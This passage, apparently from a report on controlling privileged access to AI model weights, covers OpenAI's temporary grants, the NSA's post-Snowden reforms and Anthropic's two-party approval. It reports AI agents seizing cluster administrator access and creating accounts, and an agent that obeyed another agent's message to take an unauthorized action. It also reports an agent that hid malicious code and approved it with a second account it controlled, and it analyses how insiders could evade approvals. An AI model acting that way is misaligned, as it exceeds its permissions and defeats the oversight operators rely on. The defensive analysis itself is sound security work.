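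The model could suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relied on the requester and the approving colleague to catch mistakes. They are more likely to notice a role that is too narrow, because it stops the administrator from doing the job, than one that is too broad. A malicious administrator can also ignore the suggestion and request the broad role. OpenAI published no figures on how often the suggestions were right or whether people ended up with narrower access.

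OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online in May 2026, still lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with multi-factor login and detailed logging.

### A grant from request to expiry

AccessManager is an example of just-in-time access. OpenAI described its policies, approvals and expiry times, but not how it decided who could make a request or how it reviewed grants afterward. The sequence below fills those gaps with common practice, using an invented case in which a storage server starts to fail shortly before 14:00.

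1. The operator has already decided who is eligible for each role. The administrator works on the storage team and may therefore request storage roles, but holds none of them at the moment.
2. At 14:00 the administrator requests a role that permits repairs on that one server, for two hours.
3. The administrator gives a reason and links to the fault report.
4. The system checks the request against the policy. It confirms that the administrator is eligible, that two hours is within the limit and that the fault report is still open.
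5. Because the server holds checkpoints, the policy requires a colleague's approval. The system shows the request to an approver and doesn't let the administrator approve it alone.
6. At 14:10 the system adds the administrator to the role, much like the temporary role membership that Google uses. The server now accepts the administrator's commands.
7. At 16:10 the system removes the administrator from the role. If the repair is unfinished, the administrator has to ask again.
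8. Later, a reviewer compares what the administrator did with the stated reason, and looks for anything that would outlast the grant, such as a new account.

Several of these steps are easy to weaken. If nobody updates the eligibility list, people who have moved to other teams can still request their old roles. If renewal takes one click, an administrator with a week-long grant can renew it every week and effectively have standing access. OpenAI did not say how long its grants lasted or whether a renewal needed fresh approval.

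Some access can also outlast the grant. Kubernetes checks each new request against the user's current roles, so removing a role blocks the next request. But a command session that is already open may continue, just as an SSH session can continue after its certificate expires. A storage token that the administrator obtained during the grant may also work until it expires. The operator has to limit these separately.

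The system that issues the grants must also be reliable. If it fails, administrators without standing access can begin repairs only through a break-glass route.

### How far does the risk fall?

One way to measure the benefit is to count the hours people hold privileges. Suppose a cluster has 30 administrators who each need four two-hour grants a month.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Person-hours of privilege a year |
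|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 30 people × 8,760 hours | 262,800 |
| Temporary grants | 30 people × 4 grants × 12 months × 2 hours | 2,880 |
| Temporary grants that reach the weights, if one in ten does | 2,880 ÷ 10 | 288 |

The temporary grants leave about 1% of the original exposure. This is a real improvement against a thief who buys an administrator's password and tries it once, because the account has no special privileges 99% of the time. If narrow roles let only a tenth of the grants reach the weights, the exposure that matters most falls to about 0.1%, as the last row shows.

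The risk of theft may not fall nearly as far, because an attacker can wait for a grant. Each administrator in the example receives one every 7.6 days on average. If the grants are evenly spaced, an attacker who takes over an administrator's laptop at a random moment will wait just under four days on average for the next grant, and at most about eight. The intruders at the US Treasury stayed for about three months, long enough for about a dozen grants.

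A two-hour grant is also long enough to copy a one-terabyte model nine times at 10 gigabits per second. Cutting the grants to one hour would halve the figure in the table but still leave time for four copies.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 70% of attackers who take over an administrator's account try it once at a random moment, and 30% wait for a grant. With standing access, all of them get in. With temporary grants that are active 1% of the time, about 1% of the first group and nearly all of the second get in, or about 31% overall. The grants reduce the time the account has access by 99% but successful attacks by only 69%. For an AI company, the share of patient attackers may well be higher, since a government that wants the weights can wait.

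An attacker does not have to wait if the stolen account can request a grant. On a large cluster, the attacker could usually cite a real fault as the reason, since failures are frequent. Reflection's training job had to recover from them nearly five times a day. The operator can prevent malware from making requests on its own by requiring the administrator to touch a hardware key for each one. However, the malware could still act during a grant that the administrator requested for legitimate work.

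A grant's time limit does little to stop a malicious administrator, who can volunteer for a repair that needs the right role, get approval for a legitimate reason, and copy the weights while fixing the server. The grant system does provide useful evidence by recording who asked for access, when and why. Sharp would have had to explain a request in the middle of the night, or commit the theft during working hours, when colleagues might have noticed it.

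Approval adds less protection when it becomes routine. The 30 administrators would make 1,440 requests a year, or five to six each working day, and almost all would be legitimate. An approver who has never seen a bad request has little reason to read the next one closely. Administrators waiting to repair a stalled training job will also press for a quick answer.

The operator can address this by approving low-risk requests automatically and having people review only the rest. If only the one grant in ten that reaches the weights needs a colleague's consent, approvers will see 12 requests a month and can examine each one. It is harder to say how much a second person then adds, a question that also applies to Anthropic's two-person rule for weights. OpenAI's flexible policies permitted this division between automatic and human approval. The company later made it an explicit goal. Its job advertisement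 for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes making routine access automatic while keeping sensitive access "contextual, time-bound, and accountable."

OpenAI had other defenses against someone who obtained a grant. Its research network blocked outgoing traffic to any internet address not on an approved list, so a thief with access to the weights would still have needed a way to get them out. An administrator who could change the list could have created a way out. OpenAI required multi-party approval for changes to deployed code, and automated checks enforced the expected settings on its infrastructure, usually several times a day. Those checks might have reversed an unauthorized change within hours, but stealing a large model can take only minutes.

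### Credentials that belong to software

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents under test gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters through software services. Temporary grants for people do not prevent this, because services have their own credentials. A scheduler has to restart jobs at night, and a deployment program has to install updates, without waiting for a person's approval, so operators tend to give such programs standing access.

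A single service that always has administrator rights adds 8,760 hours of privilege a year, about three times as many as all 30 administrators in the example combined under temporary grants. With ten such services, temporary grants for people reduce total exposure from 350,400 hours to 90,480, about a quarter of the original. Anyone who takes over one of these services can use its rights without making a request, giving a reason or getting approval.

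Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for one internal service, according to its technical report on the incident. When several programs share a credential, a log entry may not show which program acted. An operator also can't cut off one program without cutting off the others or replacing the credential everywhere, which is a reason to hesitate when speed matters. OpenAI sensibly removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, but this evidently wasn't enough by itself, since the agents gained administrator access to the cluster about two weeks later.

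It is safer to give each program its own identity and a token that expires within minutes or hours, because a thief can then do less with a copied token. Short lifetimes give little protection if an attacker controls the program itself, since the program renews its token automatically and the attacker can use each new one. Narrow permissions then matter more. A service that distributes software packages, for example, doesn't need permission to change who may administer the cluster.

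Deployment systems need particular care because they are built to make changes across a cluster. In 2024, OpenAI restricted who could create or start its deployment pipelines, partly because the pipelines had access to secrets. Otherwise, an engineer with no administrator role could have written a pipeline that used those secrets to act as an administrator. A review of standing access therefore has to cover who can control each privileged service, as well as who has a privileged account.

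### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, states that the company reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges" and remove shared services that might be vulnerable. It doesn't specify whether the privileges belonged to people or to software, and it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much standing access remains.

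According to the technical report, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, which shows why a review has to look for access that outlasts a grant. OpenAI also moved the checkpoints of the models involved to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began to replace their encryption keys. Deleting spare copies reduces the number of places where a person or program with the right access can read the weights.

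OpenAI expanded its monitoring so that all research environments meet a common minimum for identity and access, network traffic and the systems that control the clusters. An alert about unusual identity-related requests on July 19 started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity, which is some evidence that this kind of monitoring works. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop.

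The company has since set time limits for responding to concerning model behavior. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, the activity could continue for an hour, which is long enough to copy a large model. OpenAI is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

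OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that by October the company had built offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models, and had used its strongest models to attack the environments' boundaries. These measures address the threat from models under test, but administrators and the services they use still need a way to reach the machines.

### Grants for AI agents

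AI agents will also need privileged access if they take over administrators' work. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Its job advertisement, online in June 2026 before the incident, set out plans to extend AccessManager to agents as well as people. Each agent would receive temporary permission for particular actions, without shared credentials, and a full record would show who was responsible. The team would also map which people, agents and services could reach which resources. This map could expose a forgotten service with administrator rights.

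Suppose an administrator asks an agent to restart a failed training job. Under such a system, the agent would use its own identity and receive permission to restart that job on the affected nodes. The permission would expire when the task ended, and the log would record both the agent and the administrator who delegated it. If the agent instead used the administrator's login, investigators could not easily tell which of them had issued a command, and the agent could do everything the administrator could.

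A time limit that suits a person may be far too long for an agent. An agent that takes one action per second can take 7,200 actions in two hours, and several agents can work at once. For agents, limiting the actions, the machines and the amount of data makes more sense than relying mainly on a time limit.

Human approval is difficult at that speed. One alternative is to have another model review each risky action before it happens. OpenAI offers this as "auto-review" in its coding agent, Codex, where the reviewing model can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested. That is encouraging, but the attacks had already happened, and an agent that knew about the reviewer might behave differently. By November 2026, OpenAI had combined automatic review with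 separate agent identities and sandboxes to run agents for long periods.

Approvals must also come from somewhere that agents can't write to. During the July incident, one agent had doubts about an unauthorized action but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions. An access system should not depend on that training, and can instead require a signature from a person's hardware key, which another agent can't produce by posting a message.

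1Password, a password-manager company, describes a further safeguard that works for agents much as a credential vault works for administrators. A gateway adds the credential to each agent request and forwards the request only to a permitted destination. An agent hijacked by malicious text can still send harmful requests, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere. The operator has to protect the gateway as carefully as a vault.

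## The NSA after Snowden: the two-person rule and its audit

OpenAI required a colleague's approval before anyone could reach the storage that held its unreleased weights, but it has published little about how well the rule worked. More is known about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which promised a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after one of them, Edward Snowden, copied a vast number of classified documents and gave some to journalists. Three years later, government auditors checked several of the agency's reforms and found unlocked server racks. The agency also couldn't show them how many privileged users it had when the reforms began.

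### What Snowden's job allowed

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). In spring 2012 Snowden became an administrator at the NSA's center in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between the servers staff used to share documents.

Snowden didn't need special privileges to read much of what he took. According to NPR's *Officials* (2013), the leaked documents had been on an internal site open to anyone with the right top secret clearance. Snowden's duties included moving the most sensitive ones somewhere safer, which gave him a reason to handle them in bulk. One official told NPR that he "was observed, but it was his job."

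The committee dates the start of the mass copying to July 12, 2012. Snowden used two common download programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators, and wrote short scripts to collect numbered web pages in order. He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. The committee reports that he persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials, which gave him access to material that his own account could not reach.

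Snowden's copying set off no alarm for abnormal traffic because his normal work involved similar transfers. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked why, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. His new desk lacked the type of workstation he had been using to get files out, so he drove 20 minutes to his old desk after hours. He had no work reason to go there, and the NSA had evidently not ended his access to it when he changed jobs.

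Snowden disputed the committee's report, calling it a "parade of falsity," according to Common Dreams' *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating, Says Snowden* (2016). The committee did not interview him or his coworkers, to avoid disturbing a possible trial. It spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the coworkers, so its account of the borrowed credentials is secondhand. The committee and the auditors both say he removed about 1.5 million documents, while a Reuters story carried by VOA put the number he was believed to have accessed at 1.7 million. The committee also rejects his claim to be a whistleblower, but his motive makes little difference to access control, since any employee who decides to copy secret files can exploit the same weaknesses.

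### What the NSA promised

On June 18, 2013, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). By July the agency was introducing a two-person rule. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a news report of Alexander's description, in which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered together. Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

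He announced a second reform at Fordham University in New York on August 8 (date from The Washington Times, 2013). The agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent," he said, though "not fast enough" (The Fiscal Times). That would leave about 100 of the original 1,000. Automated cloud systems would take over much of the work, an approach that Google has since developed much further.

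In September, the NSA's technology chief, Lonny Anderson, told NPR that anyone with administrator privileges was "not going to do anything alone." The agency had also restricted thumb drives to areas under two-person control.

These announcements covered three kinds of two-person rule, and each obstructs a different theft:

- A rule for entering machine rooms makes it harder to remove a disk or plug in a device unseen. It has no effect on someone who logs in remotely.
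- A rule for copying files to removable media applies at the point where data leaves the network.
- A rule for administrators' actions on the network puts a second person beside the one typing, or requires that person's consent first.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden would have taken much less, or been stopped altogether, if the NSA had required two-person control of removable media, disabled such media where staff didn't need them, and detected misuse of download tools. The committee had the benefit of hindsight, but its conclusion is persuasive because he had no legitimate reason to take files out of the building. His transfers inside the network, however, would have looked like routine administrative work to a colleague watching them. If coworkers did lend him their credentials, some might also have approved his requests.

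### What the auditors checked

The NSA grouped its reforms into a program called Secure the Net, which had 40 measures by 2015. The director wanted them all finished by June of that year, but the agency told Congress that month that it had completed 34. Congress ordered an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (August 29, 2016). The government released a redacted version in June 2017 after The New York Times sued for it (Savage, *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, 2017).

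The auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, all related to privileged access, and visited four sites. They picked measures they considered higher risk and did not choose the sites at random, so their results can't be generalized to the other 33 measures or the rest of the agency.

| Measure | Result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Done | The model sorts administrators into tiers with different levels of access |
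| Count of system administrators | Done | The agency categorized them and removed privileges that some users did not need |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly done | Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk users could still log in without it |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done | The agency had not fully introduced it |
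| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively done | The number kept rising after the agency began re-enrolling users |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively done | The number rose over the following year |

Data transfer agents are staff whom the NSA authorizes to copy files to or from removable media, the route that most concerned the House committee.

In the audit, "two-person access" means access to rooms. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that staff followed consistent procedures to authorize entry, but the agency had no guidance on managing keys and did not supervise people and equipment well enough inside. Two people who enter together may work in different aisles, and an unlocked rack lets either of them reach servers unrelated to their task. None of the seven measures concerned a second person's approval of an administrator's commands, so the audit is not evidence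 for or against such a rule.

### Counting privileged users

The NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the leak. It had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a total that it later could not support.

The agency then revoked one group of users' privileges and told them to reapply with a reason, but it did not do this for the other privileged users. People were still reapplying in September 2013, yet the agency recorded July as the date it finished reducing the number of privileged users.

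According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA should have used the count from this exercise as a baseline, but instead used it to report a reduction. The agency did the same with data transfer agents. Its list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in early 2014 it made everyone reapply. It found that the number of requests was below its own unsupported estimate and declared the measure complete.

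Measuring a cut against a guessed baseline can hide growth. A hypothetical company guesses that it has 400 privileged users, revokes everyone's access, approves 250 new requests and reports a cut of 37.5%. The true number beforehand may have been 240, in which case the total rose. Over the next year, managers give eight more people access each month for urgent work and later remove it from only three of them. The total reaches 310, which is 24% above the measured count of 250 but still 22.5% below the original guess.

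Officials blacked out the NSA's totals before releasing the audit, so outsiders can't work out how much the number grew or whether the agency achieved Alexander's 90% cut. "Privileged users" is also a broader group than the system administrators he was talking about.

An AI company can avoid the problem by counting from the permissions on its systems instead of from job titles or a list that someone maintains:

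1. Export the accounts that can become root on any node, hold cluster-admin or similar Kubernetes permissions, or administer the storage, the cloud accounts, the management controllers or the login system.
2. Replace each group with its members, including members of groups inside other groups, and match every account to a named person or program.
3. Remove duplicates. If 120 people have root on the nodes, 90 administer storage and 50 do both, the company has 160 privileged people, not 210. The auditors warned that some NSA users might appear in two of its categories.
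4. Count people who hold privileges permanently separately from those who can request a temporary grant, and count programs separately from people.
5. Save the dated result where the administrators can't edit it, and run the same export every month.

The company can then log in to a few randomly chosen machines and compare the accounts there with the list. If a machine has an account that isn't on the list, the export missed a source. This check takes little effort and would catch an SSH key that someone had added by hand.

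### The agency's reply and later checks

The NSA's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, agreed with all the recommendations. In a letter printed with the audit, he called it a good news story that the agency had made "extensive progress" in a short time, and pointed out that no single measure could remove every threat. He also said meeting the June 2015 deadline had not been feasible. The auditors accepted that the agency could not eliminate insider risk, but they refused to soften their findings. They objected that his plan to extend two-stage login still left out some system and network administrators.

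In the month of the audit, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of NSA hacking tools. The authorities also charged Harold Martin, a contractor, with taking home 50 terabytes of data from the NSA and other agencies, Savage reported. The timing made the audit's findings look urgent but doesn't show that the missing controls would have prevented either case.

A second audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), came out that December. Most of its findings are blacked out, but its recommendations are less heavily redacted. More than four years after the leak, the agency was still working on its inventory, and the audit recommended that it identify every device on its networks, find out how many separate networks it had and where they were, and decide how to monitor the computers on which it was not yet recording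 users' activity. The audit also recommended that the director verify that the reforms the agency had reported as complete met their goals.

The director, Admiral Michael Rogers, accepted the criticism, including that the agency lacked a prioritized strategy and sufficient internal controls. He expected to complete the improvements by the third quarter of fiscal year 2018 (April to June 2018). One goal was to prevent administrators from acting unobserved or hiding what they had done.

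The room controls apparently remained a problem after that date. Defense One (2019) reported in July that the NSA's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person access controls.

### Why the reforms stalled

Haste was part of the cause. The NSA's deputy chief information officer repeatedly told the auditors that the agency had cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks first. It did not complete a risk assessment until April 2016, and it wrote some internal reports on measures after declaring those measures finished. Smithberger defended this as a response to an emergency. That defense is reasonable for locking doors and restricting thumb drives, which an organization should do at once after such a leak. It is weaker for the user count, because saving a dated copy of the list before changing it takes little time.

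Divided authority made it harder to produce a reliable list of administrators. According to the NSA's response to the 2017 audit, until August 2016 its chief information officer directly managed only the office computers and large mission systems, while other departments ran the rest. A chief information officer in that position can issue a policy for all administrators but can't easily find them all, and departments have little incentive to report accounts they might then lose.

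Urgent work probably added to the numbers. Smithberger wrote that the agency's needs changed daily with world events, and the auditors recommended that approvers use a consistent process for granting privileges. Neither the letter nor the readable parts of the audit give the number of exceptions. Just-in-time grants would avoid the common problem of a manager granting access during a crisis and nobody having a reason to revoke it afterward.

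### What applies to an AI company

An AI company would find its privileged users almost as hard to count as the NSA did. It may have fewer administrators, but they hold privileges in several systems, and some cloud staff and contractors have privileges too. The company is also likely to grow quickly, so just keeping the number of privileged users constant may be progress. It should report that number alongside the size of its staff and cluster, so that readers can account for growth when judging whether it has limited access.

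Like Snowden, administrators of a training cluster have legitimate reasons to copy sensitive files, which can hide a theft. Checkpoints are enormous, so an alarm based only on transfer size would either go off constantly or miss a theft. The destination is more informative, because checkpoints routinely move between storage servers, but a transfer to an administrator's workstation needs an explanation. The company should also cancel a person's old access on the day they change jobs.

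Locked racks matter wherever disks hold model weights, especially if the weights are unencrypted. On rented hardware, the cloud provider controls the building, so the developer has to ask for evidence that the provider's rules work. An auditor who tries the rack doors, as the Defense Department's did, provides better evidence than a written policy.

Requiring two people in the room, however, does not stop an attacker who logs in from another country with a stolen account. Two-stage login can, but only if every privileged account requires it. Otherwise, the attacker can use an account that doesn't.

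Other parts of the case are specific to the NSA. Few companies have thousands of sites to secure, and an AI developer can often keep its weights in a few places. The NSA had deliberately made documents available to many analysts, partly because agencies had failed to share information before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Far fewer people need direct access to model weights. Most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it, so a company can restrict access to the files with less harm to its work.

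The other large difference between the NSA and most companies is the clearance system. The NSA gave Snowden two polygraph tests before he moved to Hawaii, the first inconclusive. Investigators had also re-examined his background in 2011, but they never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA. When the NSA first hired him as a contractor, it checked a shared database about three weeks too early to see an entry that later led the CIA to refuse him access. Most companies can't investigate their staff as intrusively, and Snowden's case gives them little reason to think vetting could replace technical limits on what one administrator can do.

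## Anthropic: two-person approval for access to model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires a second person's approval before an employee can access model weights. The NSA's auditors examined two-person access to rooms, whereas Anthropic's rule protects files, so it also applies to an engineer who logs in remotely. The company has described the rule several times since 2023 but has not published an audit of it or figures on how many requests approvers refuse.

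### From a proposal to a working control

Anthropic argued publicly for "two-party control" in July 2023. It compared this to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to review rules in food production, medicine and finance. It wanted the control on every system involved in developing, training, hosting or running the most advanced models. It thought even small AI labs could manage this. Anthropic was still introducing the control at the time.

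According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), by October 2024 the company had a more specific plan to combine multi-party approval with mandatory review of production code, so that nobody would keep permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly.

The control was in place by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents two-party control as one of the main additions among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce, but did not list them.

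Later documents keep the rule. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic extended the description to "other sensitive resources" and redacted part of a footnote about it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis on ai.rud.is, the next report, published in August, lists ten security controls, including two-party approval, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the approval rule has a known gap.

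Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a company-wide security effort that began in April and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the machines that hold weights or customers' data. The 2023 design, in which no person has persistent access, had evidently still not been fully implemented almost three years later.

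### What happens in a request

Suppose a checkpoint will not load and an engineer needs to open the file to find out why. Under the procedure that Anthropic described in 2025, the engineer must do the following:

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key. Someone who has only stolen the engineer's password gets no further.
2. The engineer gives a justification. The approver can compare it with the fault report, and an investigator can later compare it with what the engineer did.
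3. A second person authorizes the access at the time of the request. Nobody can collect approvals in advance and save them for a quiet night.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period, much like OpenAI's temporary grants.

Other controls restrict where the engineer can use the permission. According to the February 2026 report, systems containing weights accept logins only from devices that Anthropic manages and has approved, and they reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A thief who copies the engineer's login token to another computer should therefore be unable to use it.

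An attacker with malware on the engineer's own laptop can get past most of these checks, but still needs the second person's approval. This case best fits Anthropic's stated purpose for the rule, which is that taking over one employee's account should no longer be enough to expose the weights.

### Approving access and approving commands

Anthropic's approver approves access for a limited period. Anthropic does not describe any requirement that the approver see or approve the commands run during that period. An engineer approved to inspect a damaged checkpoint may be able to do much more with it if the operator has defined the permission broadly.

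| Operation | What it involves | Risk once someone has approved access | Anthropic control that could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A program loads the weights into memory | The user copies them from there | Automatic expiry |
| Copying | The user makes another file inside the cluster | The copy sits in a less protected place after the grant ends | Restrictions on where weights may be stored |
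| Exporting | The weights leave the protected network | The thief can run the model anywhere | Limits on outgoing data |
| Changing permissions | The user gives another account access | The other account keeps its access after the grant ends | Review of infrastructure changes |

An operator could require separate approval for each row. People often read weights during debugging and research but should rarely export them, so requiring a second or even third approver for exports would cause little delay. A saboteur would need permission to overwrite the file, which permission to read need not include.

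The limit on outgoing data is especially useful because it does not depend on anyone's judgment. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic called the 2025 version "preliminary" and hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that thieves would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed, even if they had already compromised a large part of its systems.

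A rule about access to a model's weights does not cover use of the model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but did not access the weights.

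The gap between access and commands widens when an administrator hands work to an AI agent. According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company learned of them from the deletion. If a colleague approves a person's access to weights, the approval should state whether that person's agents may also use that access.

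### How much does a second account add?

The protection depends heavily on who chooses the approver. Suppose an attacker has taken over one engineer's account and has a 1% chance of controlling each other employee's account, independently of the rest. If the system assigns one particular colleague as the approver, there is a 1% chance that the attacker controls that colleague's account too.

If the engineer may ask any of 50 colleagues, the attacker can look for one whose account is also compromised. The chance that all 50 accounts are safe is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 39%. Letting the engineer choose the approver therefore makes the rule roughly 39 times weaker against this attacker.

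The same figures give the risk for a whole company. Suppose 51 employees can request access and approve one another's requests, and honest approvers refuse every false request.

| Rule | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No second person | Any one account | 40% |
| The requester chooses the approver | Any two accounts | 9% |
| The system picks the approver at random, and each compromised account makes one request | A compromised account that draws another | 0.5% |

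Requiring a second person's approval helps even when the requester chooses the approver, but assigning the approver at random helps far more. This advantage shrinks if an attacker can keep submitting requests. If one of the 50 possible approvers is compromised, each randomly assigned request has a 2% chance of reaching that person, and after 35 requests the attacker has a slightly better than even chance of having reached them. The system can block this by sending repeated requests back to the same approver and alerting the security team when someone's requests keep failing.

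The weakest assumption here is that accounts are compromised independently. Attackers often send the same malicious message to a whole team, and a flaw in the company's login system could expose everyone at once. Suppose half of the 1% risk comes from an event that compromises every account together. Once the attacker controls the engineer's account, the chance of also controlling the assigned approver's account rises from 1% to just over 50%. Approving on a separate device, outside the ordinary login system, would help with such an event, while random assignment doesn't.

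Anthropic has not disclosed whether requesters choose their approvers. A randomly selected approver may not know the work well enough to recognize an odd request. Limiting the random choice to eight storage engineers would produce better-informed approvers, but a malicious engineer with one accomplice among the eight would have a 12.5% chance of drawing that person.

### Collusion, deception and habit

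A malicious administrator can recruit the approver instead of breaking into the approver's account. Assigning approvers at random makes this harder, since two conspirators can't simply approve each other's requests. A spy agency could also threaten an approver. Anthropic says it considered attacks that coerce employees when designing its ASL-3 controls.

Deceiving an approver is easier than recruiting one, because a large cluster has many real faults that an attacker can cite in a request. If approvers accept a well-written false request 80% of the time, the attacker will succeed about 80% of the time, whether they control 1% of approvers or none. Assigning approvers at random then helps very little, and the operator would gain more by requiring approvers to check the fault report and call the requester.

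Anthropic has published some evidence about how carefully people review requests. Its employees use Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands, and that usually asks the user before running a command that isn't on an approved list. In the February report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant. People had probably stopped being careful because almost no commands turned out to be malicious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

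These employees were checking their own agent's work, often many times a day. A colleague's request for model weights is rarer and more alarming, so approvers may read it more closely. But a similar problem appeared elsewhere at Anthropic. When automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. For weight access, it could require approvers to write down what they checked, and occasionally plant a false request to see who approves it.

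### Code that reaches the weights without a request

The servers that run Claude load its weights all the time and can't wait for a person's approval. An engineer who changes the servers' software could add a few lines that copy the weights elsewhere. The server would run those lines with its own permissions, so the approval system would receive no request.

For repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic's 2025 rules require extra reviews of some changes, assign critical files to particular teams, and make engineers sign their changes cryptographically. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for security flaws and checks whether they do what they are supposed to do. Automated tests confirm that certain protections still work, such as a rule that two machines can't exchange data.

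Anthropic said in February that people reviewed the large majority of significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Unreviewed research code is a risk if it can reach the weights under a service's identity. The operator can restrict which programs have such an identity, so that unreviewed code has to go through the approval system, as a person does.

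The second approval must come from a different person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which AI agents had internet access and reduced safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a real bug fix, then used another account it controlled to approve the change. This is easier in a public project, where almost anyone can open an account, than inside a company. Still, a company that counts approvals by account needs to be sure that each account belongs to a different employee, and service accounts and AI agents should not be able to give approval.

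### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's policy classifies malicious employees by their access to systems that process model weights, although the category names suggest a difference in skill. A "basic" insider has no permanent or temporary access to these systems. A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access or can request temporary access.

ASL-3 covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. Anyone who may submit a request under two-party control counts as a sophisticated insider, even an engineer with no particular criminal skill. The rule hinders these people, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them. An outsider who hijacks an eligible engineer's account gains the same access, but ordinary criminal groups remain within the policy's scope even then. Anthropic therefore claims strong protection against most attackers who compromise an administrator's account,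 but not against a malicious administrator.

The exclusion was narrower until May 14, 2025, when the policy explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning people working for or under pressure from a government. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it was a large change for administrator access because the policy no longer covered an engineer who is eligible to request access to the weights and decides alone to steal them.

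When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic promised to improve its defenses against more sophisticated insiders. These insiders were still out of scope in February and August 2026. According to the February report, stopping them would require more investment in security than the company had yet made.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Developers should then be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The controls would probably have to bind the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard unless its competitors do. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems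 will reach that level of capability as soon as early 2027.

The roadmap includes one measure aimed at insiders. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems. These searches could catch an engineer who gets approval and then does something unrelated to the stated reason, which the approval step can't detect.

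### Are cloud-provider staff insiders?

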